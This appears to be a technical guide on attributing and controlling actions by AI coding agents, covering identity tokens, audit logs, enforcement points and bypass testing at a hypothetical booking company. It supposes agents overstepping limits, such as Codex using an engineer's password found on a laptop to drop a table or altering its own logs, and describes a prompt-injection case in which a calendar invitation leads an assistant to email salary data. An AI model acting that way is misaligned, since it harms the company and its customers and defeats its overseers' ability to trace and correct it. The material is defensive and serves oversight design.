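A colleague who reads Codex's repair script before it runs may still miss a mistake. If the script then deletes the wrong bookings, the company has to find out which agent ran it, who asked for the work and who allowed it.

### What the record has to contain

A sufficient record of an action has five parts:

- the agent, with the version of its software and model
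- the person or organisation it acted for
- the permission they had delegated to it
- the rule that allowed the action
- what changed as a result

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends similar log fields and adds a correlation ID, a shared number that links related events in different systems. With such logs, an organisation should be able to work out which agents were active on a given day, what each could do at the time, and which policy justified each action. The list includes the resource and the action but not the state of the data before and after. An entry for an approved table deletion, for example, doesn't show which rows were in the table, so the organisation also needs the database's own change records or a backup.

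The version matters because a vendor can replace the model behind an agent at any time. For sensitive work, the Coalition wants agents to prove as they run that their code and model match a signed list. The booking company can't check this itself when the vendor hosts the model, so it has to rely on the version the vendor reports.

The company should also keep the original instruction. South points out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a 2025 white paper for the OpenID Foundation, that pressing a button in ordinary software clearly grants permission, whereas an agent has to interpret free text, images or recordings. A request to "tidy up the old bookings" could mean archiving 200 records or deleting a whole table.

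Knowing an agent's instructions also helps to classify an incident. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary US guidance mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents. It reserves the term "control incident" for significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. Applying that definition requires knowing what the agent was told and what it read.

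Running the agent again won't recover a missing record. Agents may act differently even when prompts appear identical, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six cybersecurity agencies from five countries co-wrote in May 2026.

### Shared accounts and borrowed logins

A service account is an account for software rather than a person. Suppose Codex, Claude, the update bot and a nightly reporting program all use one service account for the database. If that account deletes a table, the database log doesn't identify which of the four did it, or whether it was someone else who knows the password. Letting an agent use a person's login can be more misleading, because the log then records the name of someone who may not have deleted the table.

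People give agents their own passwords, or run them on a laptop under their own user account. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, treats both as old mistakes that companies are repeating in their hurry to deploy agents. These practices undermine non-repudiation, which means that whoever took an action cannot credibly deny it. If Codex deletes a table while using an engineer's login, the engineer may get the blame. An engineer who deleted the table can also blame Codex.

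Misleading identities can delay detection too. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every step.

Even when only one agent uses an account, someone else may have taken the actions recorded under it if its credential is a bearer token, which works for anyone who has a copy. NIST recommends tying tokens to a secret key that the sender must prove it holds, so that a stolen token is useless without the key. NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens in September.

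### Tokens that name both the agent and the person

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open framework for giving identities to running programs. When Codex starts, an identity service checks facts about the process, such as the machine and container it runs in. If the facts match what the company has registered, the service issues a short-lived credential with the agent's name in it. Codex presents the credential to the gateway and replaces it before it expires, so there is no permanent password to copy.

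The name may still be too broad. The Coalition's sample SPIFFE identity names the role of invoice agent, so two copies of that agent would look the same in a log unless the company distinguished them. SPIFFE also identifies the software but not the person it is working for.

Token exchange, which the internet standard RFC 8693 defines, can add the person:

1. The developer signs in and receives a token.
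2. Codex sends this token and its own credential to the company's authorisation server.
3. The server checks that the developer may delegate the task to Codex.
4. It issues a new, narrower token with the developer as the subject and Codex as the actor.

The gateway can then require both to have permission, and it can log both names. The standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only the developer. This leaves the same gap as a borrowed login. The Coalition for Secure AI prefers delegation for anything beyond simple operations.

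An agent that runs on a schedule may have no current user. It then acts on its own permissions, and its logged actions can be traced only to the agent itself. The Coalition therefore wants a registry that lists an owner and contact details for every agent.

Approvals also need a reliable link to a person. If Codex can control the developer's screen, a click on "approve" doesn't prove that the developer approved the action. South describes a standard, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, that sends the request and a description of the action to a separate device, such as the developer's phone. The developer authenticates there before answering, and the agent can do other work while it waits.

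### Signatures and authorship labels on code

Git, the program that tracks changes to the company's code, stores an author's name with every commit, but whoever creates the commit can enter any name. A digital signature is stronger evidence because creating one requires a particular key. But if Codex signs with the developer's key, the signature is valid and identifies only the developer. Giving the agent its own key or account avoids this.

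Some coding agents also add a line to the commit message listing themselves as co-author. Anyone can delete this line, and it applies to the whole commit, so it doesn't show which parts a person rewrote. The study of infrastructure code mentioned earlier included many pull requests from agents whose involvement nobody had disclosed. A missing label is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote the code.

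### Work passed to another vendor's agent

Suppose Codex deletes duplicate bookings for 12 customers and asks another vendor's support assistant to email them. Within the company, one authorisation server can issue every token and keep the chain of names intact. But the assistant may send the emails through its vendor's service account. The email log then shows neither Codex nor the developer, and the account may be allowed to email every customer, not just those 12. The assistant's prompts and tool calls are in the vendor's logs. If the vendor's system also drops the correlation ID, the company has to match events by time.

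MCP has had similar gaps. In October 2025, South noted that the protocol had not fully standardised how an MCP server identifies itself to the service behind it, and that servers often relied on custom code to do this. Servers could also let any agent register without being linked to a developer or company, which left nobody to hold accountable.

The Coalition for Secure AI says that when an organisation controls a chain of agents, permissions should narrow at each step and the chain should have a maximum length. It asks for less when the chain includes an outside agent, but the organisation should at least limit the scope and duration of any permission it hands over. The Coalition also says that customers of a shared service must not be able to search one another's audit logs. This protects the booking company's data, but if the vendor keeps all the logs in its own systems, the company will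 need a contract that entitles it to the relevant entries.

NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as a way to carry details of the original authorisation through a chain of people and agents. Common identity systems are hard to set up even within one government. According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the intelligence official Doug Cossa said US agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity. Until such systems exist, the company can log what it handed over, to which vendor and with what limits. The log would identify the vendor, though perhaps not the agent.

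### A deleted production table

Suppose the table of past bookings disappears from the production database at 14:02. Codex might have called a tool through the gateway, assuming the gateway's account may drop tables. Claude, running on GitHub, might have written a migration that deleted the table after the merge. Or Codex might have found an engineer's password on a developer's laptop and logged in directly. Each possibility leaves different evidence:

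| Log | Codex through the gateway | Claude's migration | Codex with the engineer's password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's log | Request and tool call | Request and the code written | Request and command, if the log survives |
| Gateway | Codex, developer, table, rule and approver | Nothing | Nothing |
| Code host | Nothing | Pull request, commit, who assigned the task and who approved it | Nothing |
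| Network proxy | Codex's connection to its model | Nothing | Codex's connection to its model |
| Database | Gateway's account, command and time | Migration account, command and time | Engineer's account, laptop's address, command and time |

The investigation should start with the database log, which shows the command that actually ran. The account it lists determines where to look next.

If the action ran under the gateway's account, the company can trace it to Codex and the developer by matching entries in the database and gateway logs. A correlation ID attached to the database session makes the match exact. If the company has only timestamps and the gateway made five similar calls in the same second, any of them could be the right one.

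If the deletion came from the migration account, the company can use the deployment record and the image's provenance to find the commit. GitHub's records then identify Claude, the developer who assigned the task and the reviewer who approved the change. The company doesn't need the agent's log to identify anyone here or in the gateway case, but the log may show whether the developer asked for the deletion or whether Claude or Codex misunderstood the request.

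If the deletion was made with the engineer's account, the database log shows the name of someone who had nothing to do with it. The address is that of the developer's laptop, and the proxy log shows that Codex was in contact with its model around 14:02. Codex may therefore have run the command, but the developer could have typed it while Codex did something else. Only Codex's own log can show which of them ran it, and if that log is stored on the same laptop, Codex may be able to alter it.

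The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend isolating agents so that they can't write to logs, and requiring a person to review and approve any request to delete logs before it goes ahead. The company could also copy each entry to a separate server as soon as Codex produces it. But even a complete log would connect the deletion only to Codex and the developer who started the session. It might not explain how the engineer's password got onto that laptop.

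### Where the guidance agrees and differs

The six agencies, the Coalition and NIST all want agents to have their own identities and short-lived credentials, with a traceable link to whoever they act for. The agencies add a trusted registry, which organisations should regularly compare with the agents actually running, and records of every delegation with an expiry time. They and the Coalition differ on several practical points, and NIST leaves some of them open:

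| Issue | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Coalition for Secure AI | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared identities | Each agent has its own keys or certificates | A group of collaborating agents may share a service account | Each agent needs its own identifier and credentials |
| Unregistered agents | Deny access | May accept short-lived, verifiable credentials with tight limits, such as read-only access | Leaves untrusted outside agents out of its initial project |
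| Sensitive work | Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | Allows financial and administrative work under the strictest controls | Possible use cases include security and software deployment |
| Human approval | Require it before high-impact actions | Require it, or stronger checks, for high-impact or irreversible actions | Warns that too many requests lead people to approve without thinking |

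The shared account for collaborating agents fits poorly with the Coalition's own advice to eliminate shared accounts as a first step. An investigator could trace an action to the group but would need other logs to identify which agent took it. The booking company has already departed from the agencies' advice on sensitive work by letting Codex work on customer records.

NIST's work is at an earlier stage. In a February paper, Booth and colleagues asked whether the details in an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task, how to keep tamper-proof records of an agent's actions and intent, and how to tie both to a person's authorisation. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. Two industry coalitions asked for durable logs and a clear distinction between what a person intended and what an agent did,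 according to Kotz in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) replied that users and agents expect more detailed results from identity systems than existing deployments can provide.

In its August post, NIST promised a follow-up on principles for lasting agent identity systems. Booth (2026) covered the subject in October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, which is a blog post rather than a standard. In November, NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) was still collecting comments on its project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and had not yet produced its planned practice guide, which is to include worked implementations.

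### From attribution to responsibility

Technical attribution identifies the agents, people and systems that took part in an action. Responsibility is a separate matter of who should have prevented the harm and who must put it right. If Claude's migration deleted the table, the records connect the deletion to at least the developer who assigned the task, the reviewer who approved the change, the administrator who let migrations drop tables, and Anthropic, which supplied the agent.

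How responsibility is divided depends on what happened. If the developer asked for the deletion and the reviewer knowingly approved it, the decision was theirs. If the developer asked for a faster search and the deletion was buried in a large change, the company may have given its reviewers too much to read. If a faulty agent framework ran an action while its approval was pending, which Khan's tests showed can happen, the framework's developers should fix the fault. Whether a vendor must also pay for the damage depends on the contract and the law. Customers will probably hold the booking company responsible in every case, because that is who they dealt with.

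The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to define legal accountability and ownership of risks in their policies. They don't specify how a vendor and its customer should divide these responsibilities. They also warn that when several agents each make part of a decision, it can be hard to determine which component or design choice caused an error.

A logged approval can make responsibility look clearer than it is. NIST compares frequent approval requests to an attack in which criminals keep sending login prompts until the victim accepts one. If a developer approved 200 actions in a day, the log ties each action to that developer but doesn't show that they understood any of them. The company should therefore give every agent a named owner with the authority to change its permissions and shut it down. Holding someone responsible for an agent they can't control would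 be unfair and wouldn't prevent another incident.

### When one vendor supplies the agent and the gate

GitHub supplies Copilot and runs the merge gate that checks Copilot's changes. Similarly, OpenAI's automatic reviewer can decide on requests from Codex. A vendor in this position has a commercial reason to let its own agent work with few interruptions. After an incident, it may also hold the records that would show whether its product was at fault.

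None of the incidents described so far shows a vendor relaxing a gate for its own agent. GitHub's approval rule for Copilot's pull requests is stricter than its general one. A vendor can also record details of its agent's work that an outside gate would never receive. But if administrators let Copilot's reviews count as approvals, one product may both write and approve a change.

Combining the two roles is risky even if the vendor acts in good faith. An agent and its reviewer may share blind spots, and an attacker who breaks into the vendor's systems might reach the agent, the gate and the log together. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs.

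The booking company can get some of this independence while staying on GitHub. It can copy GitHub's audit log to storage that GitHub doesn't control, and require approval from a person or another vendor's model. If it runs its own database, it also has a separate record of what changed there. A gate from an independent supplier would separate the roles further, but that supplier would need access to the company's code.

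### Detailed logs and privacy

The six agencies want organisations to monitor prompts, tool calls, memory and internal reasoning as well as final outputs. At the booking company, these records would contain customers' names and travel plans, and perhaps a developer's complaints about colleagues, typed into a prompt. They could also contain passwords, since NIST lists logs among the places where people leave credentials unprotected. A complete log of every agent's work would be a valuable target for an attacker, and managers could use it to watch staff.

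Identifying who was responsible takes much less data than keeping the full context of every call. If the company's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day, one-kilobyte entries recording the identities, permission, rule, action and correlation ID would take up about 3.7 gigabytes a year. Keeping the full context, at an average of 400 kilobytes per call, would take about 1.5 terabytes a year. The agencies acknowledge that much of this material may be repetitive or of little use for oversight, and recommend storage methods that reduce the volume without losing critical information.

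The company could keep the short entries for several years and the full context for 30 days, or longer for anything under investigation. It should remove passwords from both before storing them. Opening the full context could require two people and a recorded reason, so the company could investigate a deletion without giving every manager access to developers' prompts. If someone discovers a slow leak after six months, the log will still show which agent sent the data and for whom, but the booking note that misled the agent may be gone.

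Logs that nobody can alter also cause a problem if a customer asks the company to erase personal data. The Coalition for Secure AI wants immutable logs but also data minimisation, which means keeping no more personal data than necessary. The company can partly reconcile these aims by putting an internal customer number in the permanent entry and the name in a separate, editable table. It can then delete the name and keep the record of the agent's action, although someone might still identify the customer from the remaining details.

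## Choosing a combination of enforcement points

The booking company needs an enforcement point to stop an agent from deleting the wrong bookings, because logs can only show which agent did it afterward. It could put one inside each agent, at the tool gateway, at the database, at merge, at release or at the network edge. Using the strictest version of all six would take too much staff time and cause too much delay, so the company has to decide which ones it will depend on.

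### Six places to check one tool call

Surapani and colleagues compare six places where software can check a single tool call:

| Place | Information the check can use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Guard beside the model | Tool's name and arguments | Other software may call the tool without passing the guard |
| Guard in the runtime | The task, earlier steps and work passed to other agents | Works only within one framework |
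| Wrapper around a tool | Tool and arguments | Misses hidden side effects |
| Gateway or tool server | Object, operation and details in the token | May lack the task and the source of the instruction |
| Sandbox | Files, processes and network access | Cannot judge permissions within an application |
| Service that holds the resource | Resource and operation | Often receives only the credential holder's identity |

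A check near the model has more information about the task, but one near the resource enforces its decision more firmly.

In their example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary details to an outside address, and the assistant tries to email them. A wrapper can block all outside recipients, but it can't distinguish this message from one the user wanted. Neither can a gateway that receives only a valid token and an address. A guard in the runtime can refuse for the right reason if it has a record of what the assistant read, but only the email service can refuse a call that bypasses the runtime.

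This is a constructed example, not an experiment, and the trade-off is less regular than the summary makes it seem. The guard beside the model has less context than the one in the runtime, even though it is closer to the model. The comparison also leaves out merge and release. At merge, a reviewer can read the whole change, ask why the developer wanted it, and still refuse it. A code change, unlike most tool calls, can wait for that discussion.

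### The end-to-end argument

The end-to-end argument, raised earlier as an objection to network controls, also helps test this trade-off. Saltzer, Reed and Clark's *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984) uses copying a file from one computer to another as its main example. The data can be corrupted on disk, in memory, during a crash or in the network. Even if the network were perfect, the copying program would still have to read back the stored copy and compare its checksum, a value similar to a hash, with the original's.

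Programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology skipped that step, and some of their files were corrupted. The institute's networks verified a checksum on each hop between gateways, and the programmers assumed that this protected their files, but nothing protected the data inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and over time it corrupted source files of an operating system. The files' owners had to correct them by hand from old listings.

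A tool gateway has the same limitation, because a faulty tool behind the gateway can alter an approved request before it reaches the database. This supports the finding that checks near the resource enforce controls more firmly.

It is only partly true that the database has less context. It lacks the developer's request, but it can establish how many rows a command would delete and whether two bookings really match. Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline and advise designers to identify the ends carefully. For a deletion, one end is the developer, who knows what they wanted, and the other is the database, with the agent in between. A complete check has to connect the two ends, for example by showing the developer the affected bookings before asking for approval.

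The original argument also assumed that the ends were reliable and trusted each other. In *The end-to-end argument and application design*, Clark and Blumenthal replace "end-to-end" with "trust-to-trust", meaning that a function belongs where the people who depend on it can trust it to work. For instance, a virus filter on a mail server can compare messages to many recipients, and it protects a computer whose own filter might react too late to stop an infection. An agent that reads customers' notes could similarly be compromised before its own checks react, so the company has good reason to put the decisive check outside the agent.

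Partial checks along the way are still useful. If a network loses one message in 100, a file of 100 messages arrives complete only 37 per cent of the time, so a more reliable network avoids many repeat attempts. Settings inside agents can similarly stop bad commands early, even if the company doesn't depend on them.

The argument also doesn't rule out controls at the network edge. Saltzer and colleagues treat stopping a misbehaving program from sending out information as a separate requirement. They suggest meeting it by encrypting all traffic at the network level. Egress control is another way to meet that requirement.

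### Observing an action and blocking it

A control may observe an action without being able to stop it. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, calls observing and evaluating an action mediation, and reserves enforcement for blocking, changing or reversing it. The design observes an agent at seven points:

1. It forms a plan.
2. It retrieves information.
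3. It selects a tool.
4. It fills in the arguments.
5. It commits the action.
6. It receives the result.
7. The system seals the audit record.

Observation is useful even where the system rarely intervenes, because a later decision may depend on it, as in the payroll leak.

Commitment, when the call crosses the system's boundary, is the most important point for placing controls because it is the last time the system can stop the action without having to undo anything. After that, the company has to reverse the effect, and some effects, such as a sent email, can't be reversed. Tallam therefore wants companies to classify actions in advance by how reversible they are, and to require explicit permission for the irreversible ones.

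In this architecture, one "reasoning plane" makes each decision, and four others (network, identity, endpoint and data) carry it out. Tallam argues that if these four decided separately, each with part of the context, they could all allow an action that exceeded what the user had delegated. The argument is reasonable, but the tests covered only the core of the policy engine, not a complete system with live agents. The threat model also assumes that the reasoning plane is trustworthy, and the other four will carry out any wrong decision it makes.

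*Bounded Agents* (2026) offers a more cautious arrangement, in which all agents' actions pass through one gateway but the systems behind it keep their own permission checks. Checking again is useful because, as Zhou and Zhang's survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains, permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next. An agent allowed to read a document, for example, may not be allowed to send it to anyone. The booking company should write its shared rules once but give the database fixed limits of its own, such as a maximum number of deletions per command.

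### Scoring the six places

The table rates each enforcement point for the booking company. Coverage is the number of the 12 routes that the point covers before any repairs. The other ratings are judgements that would differ at other organisations. Low ratings are better for bypass risk, delay and upkeep, and high ratings are better for accountability.

| Place | Coverage | Bypass risk | Accountability | Delay | Upkeep |
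|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 5 routes: only agents the company runs | High: an unconfigured agent has no rules | Medium: fullest record of the request, but the agent may be able to alter it | Low: checks run locally | High: each rule needs a setting in each product |
| Tool gateway | 3 routes: agents' declared calls | High while other logins work, low once the database refuses them | High: one entry can name the agent, person and rule | Low: about a millisecond for fixed rules | Medium: shared rules, but someone must connect each tool |
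| Database | 4 routes: every change to its data | Low: the command cannot run anywhere else | Low: often only an account name | Low: part of running the command | Medium: separate permissions in each database |
| Merge | 3 routes: proposed changes, but not direct pushes | Medium: administrators may be exempt | High: records the author and approver | High: changes wait for a reviewer | Medium: few rules, but a lot of reviewers' time |
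| Release | 5 routes: everything that reaches servers through deployment | Low if nobody can edit a server directly | Medium: identifies the commit, but not the request behind it | Low: the evidence already exists | High: every build system must supply evidence |
| Network edge | 4 routes: traffic across the company's boundary | Medium: laptops elsewhere may avoid the proxy | Low: usually just a machine and an address | Low: looks up an address | Medium: the list changes with each new service |

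The table is more useful for finding enforcement points that make up for each other's weaknesses than for comparing total scores. Adding up the ratings would be misleading, because low delay doesn't compensate for an uncovered route. The database, for example, is hard to bypass but keeps a poor record of who acted. The gateway can supply a good record, but it is easy to bypass unless the database refuses other callers.

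### From a harmful effect to a set of controls

The company can choose its controls by taking four steps for each harmful effect:

1. **Find the last point before the effect becomes irreversible.** A check there can stop the action whichever way it arrived.
2. **Make that point unavoidable.** This usually means removing old passwords, exemptions and direct connections.
3. **Add an earlier point where context matters.** It should supply information that the last point lacks, such as the developer's request.
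4. **Name an owner.** Like each agent, the control needs one responsible person, who also responds when it blocks legitimate work.

| Effect | Last point | How to make it unavoidable | Earlier point | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production data changes | Database | Accept only access issued through the gateway | Gateway, which has the agent, developer and task | Head of data |
| Data leaves | Network edge for company machines; gateway for vendor-hosted agents | Send all outgoing traffic through the proxy, and all vendor agents' reads through the gateway | Runtime, which has the text the agent has just read | Head of security |
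| Unapproved code reaches customers | Deployment | Deploy only images built from the shared branch | Merge, where someone can read the change | Head of engineering |

The last point can sometimes be moved. After the PocketOS incident, Railway made deletions reversible for 48 hours, which delayed the point of no return by two days. The booking company could do something similar with backups that no agent's credential can delete. A migration needs particular care because reverting the code doesn't bring back deleted rows, so its last point is the database rather than the next release.

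An earlier check adds delay and can refuse legitimate work, so not every action should have one. Surapani and colleagues suggest three levels of control. Low-risk reads need only narrow credentials and logging. Medium-risk operations also need a check at the server. Outside messages, payments, deletions, deployments and changes to permissions need fresh approval from the person or policy authority that delegated the task.

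Naming an owner can be hard. Tallam notes that in most large companies different departments run the network, identity, endpoint and data systems. A route that crosses two departments can easily end up with no owner.

### Covering all 12 routes

The booking company needs two changes to finish its inventory. First, it applies the merge gate to administrators, which covers the direct push. Second, it makes the database allow only access issued through the gateway. It also removes the permanent database passwords held by engineers and the migration system, so Codex can no longer find one on a laptop and use it.

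An engineer who needs the console now signs in to the gateway with a second factor. The gateway opens the session and checks each command before passing it on. Scripts and migrations connect in the same way. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a suitable order, in which the gateway obtains the real credential only after authorising the action. Its gateway also identifies the user from the latest message it has verified as coming from a user in that session, rather than relying on the agent runtime to identify them.

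| Effect | Route | Tool gateway | Merge gate | Network edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | Pull request from an agent on a company machine | | ✓ | |
| Code changes | Pull request from a human or a vendor-hosted agent | | ✓ | |
| Code changes | Administrator's direct push to the shared branch | | ✓ new | |
| Code changes | Altered package pulled into a build | | | ✓ |
| Production data | Agent's call through the gateway | ✓ | | |
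| Production data | Agent's shell using a stored credential | ✓ new | | |
| Production data | Human at the database console | ✓ new | | |
| Production data | Migration in merged code | ✓ new | ✓ | |
| Data leaving | Agent's call to an outside service | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Data leaving | Agent's web request | | | ✓ |
| Data leaving | Vendor-hosted agent that reads through the gateway | ✓ | | |
| Data leaving | Human upload | | | ✓ |
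| Routes covered | All 12 together | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The three controls cover all 12 routes without relying on any agent's settings. If a developer installs a fourth agent and nobody configures it, its database access, code changes and outgoing traffic still have to go through the same controls.

The company needs all three enforcement points because each is the only control on some routes. Only the gateway controls ordinary tool calls, the shell, the console and reads by vendor-hosted agents. Only the merge gate controls the direct push and both kinds of pull request, and only the network edge controls altered packages, agents' web requests and human uploads.

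This result assumes that laptops always use the company's proxy and that servers run only images built from the shared branch. If an engineer can deploy an image from a laptop, that is a thirteenth route, and the company needs a check at release to close it.

The stricter database rule also means that nobody can repair bookings while the gateway is down. The company therefore needs emergency access, a recorded exception that lets a named person bypass a control in a crisis. It could keep one database credential that two people must unlock together, send an alert every time it is used, and replace it afterwards. That credential is another route to the database, so it belongs in the inventory.

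### When two gates share a weakness

Even with full coverage, a gate may approve something harmful, so companies add layers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual calculation. If the layers fail independently, the chance that they all miss an attack is the product of their individual chances of missing it. If two gates each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions, 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1) would get past both. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses the same figures to explain the appeal of layered defences, then asks whether safety methods do fail independently.

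Nuclear engineers have a simple correction for shared failures. The beta factor model, which the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes in its handbook on risk assessment, divides a component's failures into independent ones and ones with a common cause that disables the whole group. If *q* is each gate's miss rate and *β* is the share of misses with a common cause, then for two gates:

joint miss rate ≈ *βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)²

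With *q* = 0.1 and *β* = 0.3, the result is 0.03 + 0.07², or about 3.5 per cent. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, about 35 would pass both gates, compared with 10 if the gates were independent. A third gate with the same weakness would reduce this only to about 3.0 per cent, because it can't stop the 30 actions that pass because of the common cause. If all three gates were independent, one action would pass.

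The 30 per cent is an assumption, but some measurements of AI defences suggest stronger links. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. In all 15 measurable pairs, the defences tended to fail together, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.75. At those correlations, two gates that each miss 10 per cent would both miss 3.7 to 7.8 per cent. The defences all protected one model against one type of attacker, so the figures may not carry over to controls on agents' actions.

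Almost all of the association between the defences' failures disappeared once the researchers grouped the attacks by difficulty. The defences therefore seem to have failed together largely because some attacks were hard for all of them to stop. Buying the second gate from another vendor may not solve that problem.

Variety seems to help when models write the software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated a classic experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently, using 48 programs that five coding agents had written with 23 models. Many failures overlapped. Variety reduced the overlap, but the failures were still far from independent.

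Gates that look different can also fail together if they share a part. The NRC handbook mentions a 1998 failure at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in which the packing that seals the pumps failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps. Similarly, the booking company's gateway and merge gate could come from different vendors but rely on the same login service. If an attacker takes over an engineer's login, both gates may accept it.

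With a central decision point, the gateway and the database can both enforce the same wrong decision. In this extreme case, *β* is 1 for that type of error and the joint miss rate stays at 10 per cent. The database still prevents bypasses by refusing other callers, but it doesn't check the decision independently. A fixed limit on deletions adds an independent check because it applies even when the gateway's decision is wrong.

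In the repaired inventory, 10 of the 12 routes cross only one of the three enforcement points, so they have no second miss rate to multiply by the first. The company should add second checks where a mistake would do the most damage. Fixed database limits would give every production-data route another check, and a release check would do the same for code.

### Three organisations

Suppose a company of eight people runs an online service with one hosted database and uses three coding agents on staff laptops. It should apply the merge gate to everyone, including the founder, and keep production credentials away from the agents. The agents can work on a copy of the database with invented customer details. When production data needs repair, an agent writes a script, a colleague reviews it at the merge gate, and an automated job runs it. The company should also keep backups in an account that none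 of the agents' credentials can access.

This company doesn't need a tool gateway yet. Removing the agents' routes to production takes less work than guarding them, and a gateway that nobody has time to maintain could become a weakness. Surapani and colleagues similarly suggest that the simplest deployments start with identity, enforcement and audit, then add controls on delegation as they grow. Removing the routes does mean that an urgent repair has to wait for a colleague. If agents need to change live data several times a day, the delays will probably justify a gateway.

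Using the agents' own settings would cost even less, but it wouldn't cover agents that nobody had configured. The company also has to accept that staff can upload customer data from their laptops. A company this size could limit who has access to that data instead of buying equipment to inspect all traffic.

**A large regulated firm**, such as a bank with thousands of engineers, should use all six places, starting with payments and customer records. It has too many systems to be sure its inventory is complete, so an extra layer may catch actions on a route nobody listed. The bank also has to show auditors who approved each important change. According to Surapani and colleagues, the EU AI Act requires automatic event records for high-risk systems but doesn't prescribe an architecture.

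The bank can write its common rules centrally, but each database should keep its own limits. Different teams should control the gateway, the merge rules and the release policy, so that one administrator's mistake can't weaken all of these controls. Payments and deletions should wait for every relevant check. For low-risk actions, Tallam allows some slower checks to finish after the action, provided the system can undo it if a check fails.

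Agents from other organisations need stricter controls. Surapani and colleagues rated three configurations against seven requirements, including traceable identity and limits on delegation. An illustrative workflow between two organisations met none of them, mainly because the organisations shared no identity system, policy language or logs. The bank should therefore treat another organisation's agent as an outside caller with narrow, short-lived access, even if it is working for one of the bank's customers.

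All this slows legitimate work and requires permanent staff. A bank can justify these burdens more easily than the small company can, because one wrong payment rule at the bank could affect millions of customers.

An open-source project can't enforce agent settings or a network edge for its volunteers, who run their own agents on their own machines. It also has little confidential data to protect, since its code is public. It should concentrate its controls on merge and release. Outside contributors propose changes without write access, and tests of their code run without secrets. Only an approved workflow can publish a release, and only after a second maintainer agrees.

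Publication is the last enforcement point because the project can't recall copies people have already downloaded. A tool gateway would add work without covering contributors' agents. Network limits are still worth having on the build machine, where a compromised package might send out a publishing key.

The second maintainer is there partly because the first may be the attacker, as apparently happened with xz Utils. A project with only one maintainer can't follow this advice, but it can require a second login factor for each release and build directly from the public repository. Its users still depend on one person's honesty and should wait before installing new versions.

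## Testing for routes that escape the controls

On paper, the booking company's three controls cover all 12 routes. One forgotten password, or one laptop that doesn't use the proxy, would make that untrue. The company can check with a procedure that it repeats regularly:

1. Send harmless test actions down every route in the inventory.
2. Compare each system's own record of changes with the record of what the controls approved.
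3. Review every exception, including emergency access.
4. Rehearse outages and halts.
5. Start again whenever someone adds or changes an agent, a tool or an interface.

A harmless test action resembles a harmful one but affects only something created for the test. For production data, the company could create a fictional customer and try to delete that customer's booking without approval. To test the routes out of the company, it could try to send a file of made-up names to an unlisted outside address that it owns. Each route needs one test that the control should refuse and one that it should allow. Otherwise a broken connection could be mistaken for a working control, because the action fails in both cases. The tester should also write down in advance which log entries to expect.

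The tests should run where the agent runs, under the agent's account, because an administrator's machine may follow different network rules. A fixed script is better for this than a request to the agent, because if Codex itself declines to delete the booking, the test doesn't show whether the gateway would have blocked the deletion.

Agents are more useful for finding routes that nobody has listed. NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. They advise having both people and AI systems attack the controls before deployment, but using AI only where an action outside the test's limits couldn't harm critical systems. The booking company could let an agent search a separate copy of its systems, with invented customers and no credentials that work on the real systems.

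### Comparing the database's log with the gateway's

Suppose the production database logs 10,000 changes in a month and the gateway has no matching record for 40 of them. Engineers made 31 of those changes during approved emergency access, which leaves 9 to investigate.

The comparison has to start from the database's log, because a change that bypasses the gateway leaves no entry in the gateway's log. If the company started from the gateway's log, it would find all 9,960 approved changes in the database and report a perfect match. The reverse comparison is still useful for finding approved actions that never took effect.

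The company should match log entries by correlation ID, then compare the account, the table and the number of rows. Comparing only the total number of commands would miss a faulty tool that deleted more bookings than the gateway approved, because each log would still show one command.

Someone who didn't make the 31 emergency changes should review them. An emergency approval covers a named person, a reason and a period, so the reviewer checks each change against all three. If an engineer unlocked the credential to restore bookings and also gave an account wider permissions, the permissions change should be counted with the nine. The reviewer should also confirm that the credential was replaced afterwards. Thirty-one changes during one gateway outage are unremarkable, but 31 separate emergencies in a month would suggest that engineers can't do ordinary work through the gateway.

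The nine may have ordinary explanations, such as lost gateway entries or a scheduled job inside the database, but they may also mean that an old password still works. They matter despite being a small percentage, because any one of them could be a dropped table.

A random check of 100 of the 10,000 changes has only about a 9 per cent chance of including any of the nine. CAISI, NIST's AI standards centre, similarly warns that spot checks of logs from agents' test runs may miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating. A program can compare every record, so people can concentrate on the ones that don't match.

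The same method works for the other effects, though less well for data leaving:

| Effect | Start from | Compare with | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production data changes | Database's change log | Gateway and emergency-access records | Changes made while logging was off |
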